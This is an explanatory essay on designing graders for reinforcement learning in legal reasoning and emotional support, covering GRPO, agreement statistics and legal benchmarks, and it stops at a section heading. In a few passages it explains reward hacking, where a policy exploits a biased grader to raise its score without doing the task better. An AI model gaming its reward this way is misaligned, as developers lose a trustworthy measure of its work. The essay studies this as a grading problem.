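# Grading legal reasoning and emotional intelligence for reinforcement learning

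## What does reinforcement learning need from a grader, and what is missing in law and emotional support?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use RL on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after they have learned to produce text by imitating a great deal of it. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the number that training is meant to increase the *reward*. A *grader* is any person, program or model that scores an attempt. Many papers use the word "verifier" for the same thing.

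RL has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a short program can compare the policy's answer with a known one or run its code against tests. A reward from a fixed check like this is called a *verifiable reward*. People also want language models to analyse legal problems and support people in distress, but neither task comes with such a check. A lawyer can recognise a good analysis, and a grieving person can tell a kind reply from a clumsy one, but a computer cannot apply either judgement millions of times until someone has turned it into a grader. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a proposal for training on open-ended tasks, lists the usual obstacles: no ground truth (an answer accepted as correct), expensive human labels, learned graders that the policy can exploit, and AI judges that grade imprecisely. In the essay *Verifier engineering is the moat*, a company that supplies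 training data to AI laboratories singles out legal reasoning and emotional intelligence as abilities whose graders need dedicated research. The company sells that research, so the claim is partly an advertisement, but the way RL uses a score gives reasons to believe it.

### From scores to training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the training loop into four steps. The policy writes several attempts at one prompt. A grader gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm rescales the rewards within the group to reflect how each attempt compares with the others. Then it adjusts the policy's parameters so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely. The policy learns about quality through the rewards, without needing to be shown a model answer.

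A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each attempt *i* an *advantage*:

advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of attempt *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage pushes the policy toward an answer, and a negative one pushes it away. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, of which A and B are good and C and D are bad. A correct grader gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader mixes up B and C, their advantages swap, and training pushes the policy away from B, a good answer, and toward C, a bad one.

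| Attempt | Quality | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward after the mix-up | Advantage after the mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | good | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | bad | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| D | bad | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Training now makes a good answer rarer and a bad answer more common, and it does so with exactly the force it would have used to do the right thing. The average reward is still 0.5, so a developer watching that number would notice nothing. (The figures assume the population formula for the standard deviation. With the sample formula the advantages shrink to 0.87 in size and keep their signs; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

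One mix-up does not ruin a training run, because the policy learns from the average over many groups. Rad and colleagues summarise that average with Youden's index *J*, the share of good attempts that the grader passes minus the share of bad attempts that it passes. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. The confused grader in the example passes one of two good answers and one of two bad answers, so its *J* is 0. In their mathematical model, the policy improves when *J* is above zero, drifts without direction at zero, and gets steadily worse below it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks while corrupting the rewards by controlled amounts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below, roughly as the mathematical model predicts.

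The model assumes that a grader's mistakes fall at random among the good attempts and among the bad ones, so beating chance, which almost any sensible grader in law or emotional support does, may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that random mistakes mostly slow learning down, although they also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. But when mistakes depend on a feature of the attempt that the policy can learn to produce, training can stall or collapse, even if the mistakes were rare at the start. A judge that scores confident prose too generously makes mistakes of this kind, and they allow *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the intended task any better.

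GRPO also needs rewards to differ within the group. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A grader that gives every polite condolence message four out of five may be right each time and still be useless for training. The algorithm also can't reinforce good attempts that never occur, so in Rad and colleagues' analysis, a policy that never produces a good attempt at a prompt does not improve on it.

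This training takes a very large number of verdicts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the policy, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million graded attempts. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Who or what does the grading

DeepSeek could obtain 5.3 million verdicts because its grader was a program, which costs almost nothing to run. Programs make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. Such checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while software tests tend to accept incorrect ones. Another audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark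 of real programming problems. For 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests.

Where no program can check the answer, developers often use a *reward model*, which learns from people's preferences between outputs to predict how good a new output is. Once trained, it scores an attempt quickly. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using an earlier DeepSeek model's preferences in place of people's. The company did not use reward models for mathematics or code because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs. General requests are the category closest to legal advice and emotional support. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek included these requests and their reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, again because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

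An *AI judge* is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It takes at least one model call per attempt, and it can follow a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the response. AI judges tend to pass too many bad responses. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on a set of mathematics problems, where the right answer is not in dispute. An AI judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. This gives a *J* of about 0.5 for the judge and 0.9 for the checker.

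Human experts can recognise merits that no program or rubric foresaw, but they are slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing who or what had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At an hour per attempt, grading DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would take about 2,700 years of full-time work. Experts therefore rarely grade attempts during training. Instead, they write the criteria or label examples, and a faster grader imitates them. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

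### Agreement and validity

A figure like 71% is hard to read by itself, because two graders who flip coins will also agree quite often. Statistics of *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which independent graders give the same verdicts, correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians label 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17 recordings (85%). One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "abnormal" 13.5% of the time and on "normal" 38.5% of the time, for 52% agreement by chance. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it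 is perfect, is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, also corrects for chance, but it assumes that all graders share one underlying rate and adds a correction for small samples. On this scale, GDPval's 71% agreement comes to only 0.42 if each comparison is a choice between two options, with 50% agreement by chance.

How well experts agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.996), which covered whether a computed value was right or a required field was present. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, three people with a background in the subject graded 20 statements from model answers and gave identical scores to only 3. Identical scores are a demanding standard, but the intraclass correlation, an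 agreement statistic for scores on a scale, was also low, at 0.37. The project's automated grader still tracked the three graders' combined judgement closely. An AI judge can thus approximate the average expert's judgement in a field where individual experts are unreliable guides to it.

If every judgement is split into factual checks until the experts stop disagreeing, the checks may no longer measure the intended skill. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the skill it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, and nearly half of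 those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that the score reflected the thing measured. The reviewers also had some trouble agreeing with each other, with an average kappa of 0.52 on the 46 papers that two of them coded.

Multiple-choice questions in law are easy to grade, and the graders never disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, describes a study in which law students worked with help from GPT-4. They gained 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but none on essays. If both formats measured the same skill, the help should have raised both scores. A policy rewarded on multiple-choice questions might get very good at choosing options without improving at legal writing. In emotional support, a program could award a point whenever a reply contains "I'm so sorry for your loss". Two copies of the program would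 agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but the reward would only measure how often the policy uses that phrase.

Human grades have this defect in a milder form. Nagl cites findings that law exam answers get higher grades when they are longer, have more legible handwriting or use more legal jargon. A grader trained on those grades will learn the same biases.

### Five properties of a trainable task

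In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to verify. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: objective truth, speed, scale, low noise and continuous reward.

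Wei does not measure the relationship, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade have the first four properties. Wei adds that benchmarks without those properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the argument, because results that come almost entirely from checkable tasks cannot show how badly training goes on other tasks. Still, the five properties fit the mechanics of GRPO well as a list of what a reward has to provide.

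One contract-law question is whether a supplier and a buyer have a contract when the supplier offers 500 chairs for delivery on 1 May and the buyer replies, "Agreed, but we need them on 8 May." Under the traditional common-law rule they do not have one yet, because a reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all US states, a definite acceptance can be binding even when it changes a term, and lawyers could argue about whether "Agreed, but" is definite enough. An example from emotional support is a friend who writes, "Mum died three weeks ago, and everyone keeps telling me she had a good long life."

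| Property | What it requires | The contract question | The reply to the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Partly. Lawyers can agree on the rules that matter and still defend different results | Weak. Most people would reject a cruel reply, but few would agree on the best one |
| Speed | A grader can check a solution in seconds | Yes for the bare result, no for the reasoning | The friend reacts at once; whether the reply helped may take weeks to emerge |
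| Scale | A grader can check many solutions at the same time | Yes for an AI judge, no for lawyers | No for the friend, who cannot read sixteen replies as if each were the only one |
| Low noise | The verdict follows quality closely | Moderate. Length and jargon sway the grade | Poor. Thanks may express good manners, and silence may mean anything |
| Continuous reward | A grader can rank many solutions to one problem | Good. An answer can earn credit for the issue, the rule and the argument separately | Limited. The worst replies stand out, and the order of the decent ones is close to arbitrary |

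The contract question does better in every row, and it would do better still with preparation. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by working on it beforehand, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a piece of code. A law professor who drafts a marking scheme for the chairs does the same. The equivalent for the friend is much less clear, because a useful key would have to contain facts about this particular person, such as whether "a good long life" sounds to them like comfort or like an instruction to stop grieving.

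Andrej Karpathy's shorter test, in *Verifiability*, is whether a task is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the model can start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Law and emotional support differ on the first condition. A model can start over on the same legal fact pattern as often as needed, but its first reply to a bereaved person changes how that person receives the second. Training that needs sixteen attempts at the same moment of grief therefore has to use a stand-in for the person.

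### Why a task resists grading

Tasks can be "hard to verify" for different reasons, though people often group them together. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on evaluating AI, separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is difficult to check. For law and emotional support, it helps to distinguish at least five problems, because they need different remedies.

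For some tasks, the only obstacle to grading is expense. Anyone with enough money could hire lawyers to read every attempt. A cheaper approach, already common, is to pay an expert once per task to write criteria that an AI judge then applies to any number of attempts. According to Nagl, each item in PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of legal practice tasks, takes about three hours of expert time, including the rubric. Expense is mainly a problem for law. Emotional support needs expensive graders when a clinician has to look for danger signs, but the qualified judge of ordinary consolation is the person receiving it, and the difficulty is not a shortage of that person's time.

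Outcomes arrive late in both fields. The quality of a contract clause may become clear only if the parties have a dispute, possibly years after the drafting, and most clauses are never tested this way. Even then the outcome is a noisy measure, because sound advice sometimes loses in court. Still, a developer could save the advice and grade it later. In emotional support the delay is shorter, but it is much harder to attribute the outcome to one message, because how someone is coping six months later also depends on sleep, family, money and many other things. Legal exam questions avoid the problem because they have no outcome to wait for. This makes them convenient for training, but it remains unclear whether exam answers resemble advice that works.

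Some disagreement among experts comes from carelessness, fatigue or differing strictness, and averaging several graders reduces it. Other disagreement is legitimate and should be preserved. Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because it departs from the model solution. A grader built to reproduce the majority view would mark down exactly those answers, and averaging more experts would only increase its confidence. Emotional support has both kinds of disagreement too, but no equivalent law for deciding which departures to protect.

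In emotional support, however, the deeper difficulty is that the right answer depends on the person. Two graders may disagree about a reply because each is imagining a different person, and both may be right about the person they imagine. Legal advice also varies, since a cautious client and a reckless one should not get the same contract, and the answer to the chairs question depends on which law applies. But a prompt can state the jurisdiction and how much risk the client will accept, and a lawyer who has never met the client can then grade the answer. A grieving person may not know what they want until someone offers it, so finding out is part of the task. Even careful tests of professional work tend not to test this. GDPval gives the full context of each task in its prompt and leaves out work that depends on communication between people.

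Finally, there may be no written standard. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Will Brown (2026), a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, asks how to train a model when people can recognise good work in hindsight but cannot write a complete scoring rule in advance. In law, this problem applies mainly to persuasiveness and judgement, since statutes, precedents and marking schemes already exist for the rest of the work. There is no accepted text for replying to a grieving friend, so a developer has to choose the standard before building the grader, and reasonable developers could choose differently. One might reward replies that make the friend feel better straight away, while another might prefer replies after which the friend rings a sister.

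## What counts as a good legal analysis?

Lawyers have settled on a layout for legal analysis, which American law schools teach as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). A lawyer identifies the legal question that the facts raise, recalls the rule that governs it, applies the rule to the facts and states the outcome. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) used IRAC to organise a large set of tests for language models, and *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) describes it as increasingly common in legal benchmarks and prompts. But the layout does not define what makes an analysis good, and most of the difficulty lies in applying the rule to the facts.

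### One promise, two defensible answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) took a question from a contracts professor and put it to other professors and two AI systems. In the question, an aunt worries that her nephew's part-time job leaves him too little time to study. She promises him a monthly stipend equal to his wages if he quits, and he quits. The respondents had to say whether the aunt and nephew have a contract.

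American courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift, so the issue is whether the aunt's promise has *consideration*, meaning something given in return for it. Under the usual rule, the aunt must have sought something in exchange for her promise, and the nephew must have given it in exchange. Meeting the condition of a gift is not enough. If someone offers a friend lunch at a restaurant across town, the friend must travel there to get the lunch, but the person offering it is not asking for the trip in exchange.

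The application can support either result. The aunt made the promise because she wanted her nephew to quit, and he gave up a job he had every right to keep. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), New York's highest court enforced an uncle's promise of $5,000 to a nephew who gave up alcohol and tobacco, among other things, until he turned 21. On the other hand, the stipend only replaces the lost wages, and the extra study time benefits the nephew. The promise therefore looks like a gift toward his education, which he would need only once he quit. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey* (1845), Alabama's Supreme Court refused to enforce a man's promise of a home to his widowed sister-in-law, although she had given up her own home and moved her family to accept it.

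A lawyer can therefore conclude either that there is a contract or that there is none. The professors labelled the question "Vague Standard", which they used where the relevant legal standard does not obviously resolve the issue. A good answer on either side states the rule correctly, uses the facts that matter (the aunt's motive and the matching stipend) and deals with the best argument for the other side. Some questions in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian law, explicitly require the model to argue for one party and address the strongest counterargument.

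### What a conclusion-only grader rewards

Suppose a developer turns the aunt's promise into a training task whose answer key is "contract". The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Conclusion | Reasoning | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contract | The aunt sought the resignation in exchange, as in *Hamer*; the nephew's own benefit does not change that | good | 1 |
| B | Contract | Promises between relatives are always binding | bad | 1 |
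| C | No contract | Quitting was the condition of a gift, and the matching stipend shows that the aunt was not buying anything | good | 0 |
| D | No contract | A contract must always be in writing | bad | 0 |

Like the grader that mixed up two attempts, this key has a Youden's index *J* of 0. Training would reinforce B, which rests on an invented rule, as strongly as A, and would push the policy away from C. Changing the key to "no contract" would only reverse the problem. The policy can learn from this task only which conclusion matches the key.

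An answer key works better when the law gives one clear answer, but a policy can still pass a yes-or-no question half the time by guessing. If every sound analysis passes and half of the unsound ones do, *J* is 0.5. A sound analysis can also fail because of one mistake at the end.

Guha and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sale of a bicycle for $50. The model has to decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers goods, or the common law governs the contract. One sample explanation names the UCC but only restates the rule. Another adds that a bicycle is a good. Both reach the right conclusion, but Guha and colleagues credit only the second with *analysis*, which they score separately from correctness. The missing step would matter if, for example, the seller also agreed to repair the bicycle for a year. The contract would then cover both a good and a service, and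 a model that never considered why the UCC applied to the original sale would have no reasoning to adapt.

### LegalBench and its scores

Apart from those graded explanations, LegalBench mostly tests conclusions. It contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of which legal professionals wrote or labelled by hand. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers, in 35 it answers multiple-choice questions, in 8 it sorts texts into several categories, and in only 7 it must write freely. By type of reasoning, 118 tasks test interpretation of legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause lets one party audit the other's records. Another 17 test issue-spotting, 5 test recall of rules, 12 test application and conclusion, and 10 test whether a model understands how legal arguments work.

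On 1 October 2026, the public *LegalBench* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, covered 149 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The model in thirtieth place was only 4.1 points behind the leader. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 84.32%, about four points below the best of the models released in the year and a half since. The scores alone do not show whether the leader lost the remaining 11 points because the legal questions are hard or because the answer labels are doubtful.

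A score of 88% means that a model usually picks the right label for a short, mostly American legal text. Guha and colleagues left out questions on which "reasonable minds may differ", so they could not have included the aunt's promise. They also test each IRAC step on different material, whereas a lawyer has to apply all four steps to the same facts. A model could do well on every type of task and still write a memo that applies the wrong rule to the issue it identified.

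Scores on easy tasks can also mislead buyers. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a legal AI company that advertised over 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The data tested only whether a system could recognize that one case explicitly overruled another, which programs that merely count words can do almost perfectly. Much of what lawyers produce, including contracts, has no universally accepted measure of quality.

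### What sixteen professors preferred

Salinas and colleagues asked experts which answer they preferred instead of using an answer key. They invited all sixty professors who had taught from one contracts casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen from fourteen US law schools took part. Each submitted eight questions like those students ask after class. The researchers chose forty: ten about particular cases or statutes, ten about doctrine, ten hypotheticals that apply the law to new facts, and ten about the policy behind a rule.

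Each professor then answered ten questions from colleagues, with instructions to spend at most three minutes on each and to avoid research where possible. Two Google systems answered all forty: Gemini 2.5 Pro, without reference material, and NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook. The researchers told both to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions.

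Finally, the professors made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the answer they would rather give to a first-year student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors' answers, and NotebookLM won 74.8%. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Individual professors' win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%. On average, 3.5% of the judges who saw an AI answer flagged it as harmful, compared with 12.1% for a professor's answer. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

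The AI systems won about as often on hypotheticals (73–74%) as on questions about cases and statutes (77%), which suggests that they were doing more than reciting. But the professors who wrote the questions labelled eight of the ten hypotheticals as having a clear answer, and only ten of all forty questions as having an unclear one. The researchers found no significant difference between labels, but with so few unclear questions, they could have detected only a large one. Most of the study therefore concerns questions with a recognised answer that an expert can explain well or badly.

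The professors also had to write three-minute answers from memory, which is a realistic standard for office hours but a low one for legal analysis. The study included nothing like a brief or advice to a client. Of the sixteen, 38% came from the highest-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of the sixty. The researchers measured preference, so the results do not show whether students would learn more from the AI answers. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says that the team is not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

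Preference can also depend on things other than legal quality. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students generally preferred a long version of a document to a short one, but rated the long version lower when it was labeled as written by AI and the short one as written by a human. Blind comparison removes the effect of labels, but length can still influence the result. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the writing, and length was the only one that clearly made an answer more likely to win. The AI answers won more often than all seven features together predicted, which could be because their legal content was better or because their prose had some quality that the features do not capture.

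### Is there an unwritten standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard that no one had spelled out. Their evidence is that two professors who saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on hypotheticals and doctrine. If they are right, a developer could train a grader on expert choices without first writing down what makes an analysis good.

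The researchers compare these figures with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given how many judges chose Gemini, which is 52% if 76% chose it. Agreement was well above the minimum, but it would be even if the judges had no shared standard. For example, if four judges split two against two, they have no consensus, but two of the six possible pairs still agree, which gives 33% agreement when the minimum is zero.

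The agreement expected by chance is a better baseline. Two professors who each independently chose Gemini 75.9% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs (0.759² + 0.241²). With that baseline, kappa is roughly 0.37 for policy, 0.13 for cases and statutes, and 0.04 for hypotheticals and doctrine. These figures are approximate because Gemini's win rate varied slightly by category and may have differed on the pairs that several professors judged. But on hypotheticals, the category that includes the aunt's promise, knowing one professor's choice would hardly have helped to predict another's.

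This calculation is a little unfair to the professors, because kappa gives no credit for the preference for AI answers that they all had in common. If those answers really were better, that preference is itself a sign of a shared standard. There are two other signs. Judges were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over an AI one when the colleague also did well with the other judges. And an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, matched the majority of the other professors about as often as the most typical professor did, which would be difficult if their choices were mostly personal taste. (How far such judges can be trusted with legal work is a separate question.)

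The professors probably share a standard for helpful answers to first-year students, though it seems to work better for telling strong sources from weak ones than for choosing between two decent answers to a hypothetical. Part of the standard was written in their instructions, which listed clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching as things to consider but left the balance between them to the professors' "holistic judgment". A grader trained on their choices would learn that balance for short tutoring answers. To find out whether litigators or clients balance the three the same way, someone would have to collect their choices too.

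This standard also ranks models differently from LegalBench. The researchers had Llama-4 Maverick compare answers from more systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first, though it ranks 22nd on the Vals AI leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scores three points higher on LegalBench. Biases in the AI judge may explain part of the difference, but a developer who trained a model to do better on one measure could not assume that it would also improve on the other.

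### Facts that the client leaves out

Unlike students in office hours, whose questions a professor can answer on the spot, clients often omit the fact that decides the case because they don't know it matters. When they do, a good analysis has to include a question about the missing fact, which an answer key written for complete problems would not contain.

*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes SG-LegalClarify, a test of this skill. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built it with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions about Singapore law and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a version with the facts restored, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. For example, someone might ask what penalty to expect for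 speeding on an expressway without mentioning the type of vehicle, the speed or their existing demerit points. The model can ask a simulated user for these details. A panel of three AI judges then grades the response against expert-written criteria for each of the four IRAC steps.

Without web search, the best of 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria, and the average was 53.8%. The models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and they asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios. Pairing each incomplete scenario with a complete twin is important, because rewarding questions only on incomplete scenarios would teach a policy to ask them even when no facts are missing.

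Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion in only 55.6% of trials. They reached a wrong conclusion in 32.1% and no conclusion in the rest. A grader that checks only the conclusion would give no credit for good questions in the 44.4% of trials without a correct conclusion, and full credit to a model that guessed the driver's speed and happened to be right. Models were particularly weak at recalling the law, meeting 56.5% of the criteria for it even with web search.

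Noticing a gap and asking a useful question about it seem to be separate skills. In *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of consultations about Chinese civil cases, the legal model LegalOne-8B was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at formulating questions. The test was lenient, since one relevant and answerable question in two rounds was enough to pass. The instructions for writing *GRACE* questions forbid any hint that a fact is missing, because a model told to look for a gap no longer has to notice that there is one.

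Training on closed questions may make this problem worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people who handle legal problems without a lawyer, cites two experiments from 2025. Yang and colleagues found that models silently filled in missing information and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. This is likely because every question with an answer key has an answer, so a policy trained on such questions is never rewarded for declining.

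However, it is not always clear when a lawyer should hold back from a conclusion. Every analysis relies on assumptions, such as that the aunt was an adult and meant what she said. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), people labeled whether a legal conclusion followed from a text, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text gave enough support or left the matter open. Language models mostly erred by assuming too much, while formal logic programs often erred by not assuming things the text left unstated. To grade how well an analysis identifies missing facts, experts therefore have to decide which facts are worth asking about, and other experts might choose differently.

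### Help that the client can use

For someone facing eviction, a correct account of the law may be less useful than the phone number of an office that takes eviction cases. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (November 2026) reports that Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested whether 23 models could provide both. The published results cover 252 scenarios about civil problems in six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, the models could ask questions and search the web, and an automated grader applied rubrics written by legal-aid experts.

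The models met 78–87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts but only 30–50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. Most fell back on national directories, which 21 of the 23 systems included in at least 70% of their final responses. A directory is accurate, but the person still has to work out which of the listed programmes covers their area. The best overall score, 76.37% from Qwen 3.8 Max, was below the 80% that Vals AI had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact.

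A local referral is easier to check than the quality of an argument, because an office either serves a given county or does not. But referrals go out of date, and even a correct one does not guarantee help. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that legal aid organisations turned away 49% of the requests they received.

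## How reliably can lawyers and AI judges grade legal work?

The law professors who compared AI answers with their colleagues' answers gave one overall verdict on each pair, and on hypotheticals they agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. A rubric replaces the overall verdict with narrower questions, such as whether a memo names the right statute, applies it to a particular fact and mentions the filing deadline. People should find it easier to agree on these questions, and an AI judge can answer them as often as training requires. However, lawyers can agree that a criterion belongs in a rubric and still disagree about whether an answer meets it, so a rubric needs both kinds of agreement.

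### How experts write and check a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 legal tasks and 600 financial ones, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. The researchers work at Scale AI, which also helped build the Singapore benchmark on missing facts. Everyone who wrote a legal task had a law degree, and the questions are ones that lawyers or their clients would ask.

One question comes from a defence lawyer in New Hampshire. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed the officer from the driveway with a phone. The client is charged with felony wiretapping because the video has sound, and the lawyer wants to defeat the charge before trial. The rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision on recording the police. It gives 8 for recognising that the crime requires a knowing intent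 to break the wiretapping law, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. It deducts points for raising stock defences such as the right to a speedy trial.

An expert who writes a criterion chooses one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level, on an overall scale from −10 to +10. Each criterion must be correct, test only one thing, contain all the information the grader needs, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. Together, the criteria must describe a perfect response without counting anything twice. A second expert reviews the task, and an automated check looks for criteria that break the rules.

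Every legal criterion also belongs to one of eight categories. *Legal accuracy* covers whether the response identifies the applicable law and states it correctly and completely. *Application of law to the facts* covers what that law requires or permits in this particular case. The other categories are procedure, handling of uncertainty, practical usefulness, disclosure of risks, additional insight and following instructions.

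The grader marks each criterion as present or absent, and the score is a weighted share:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria present ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 8 and 8 points and one negative criterion worth −5. A response that meets the 10-point criterion and one 8-point criterion, but also makes the mistake the negative criterion penalizes, scores (10 + 8 − 5) ÷ 26, or 0.5.

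Even careful experts find these rules hard to follow. Three criteria in the New Hampshire rubric, worth 8 points each, credit versions of the argument that the officer could not expect the conversation to stay private. One covers a public place, another covers the client's home, and the third covers both. A response that overlooks the argument loses all 24 points, though making it once in general terms might be enough to earn them.

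Akyürek and colleagues tested both kinds of agreement. Experts who had not written the task accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. The median legal task has 17 criteria, so a typical rubric would contain about one that another expert rejects. Two experts and several AI judges then graded answers to 101 tasks from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experts' kappa with each other was only 0.589. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. (These figures combine law and finance.)

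The experts thus nearly always accepted the question but often disagreed about the answer. Raters in the MKA benchmark agreed almost unanimously, but they only had to check computed values and required fields. A criterion such as "argues that the officer had no reasonable expectation of privacy" leaves more room for disagreement, because one grader will accept a passing mention and another will want reasons. Even when a legal judgement is broken into smaller criteria, many of them still require judgement.

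By this measure, a developer would gain nothing by replacing o4-mini with another expert. But kappa does not distinguish scattered mistakes from consistent ones that a policy can learn to exploit. To tell which kind a judge makes, the developer has to check the direction of its errors as well as their number.

### From court judgments to trees of issues

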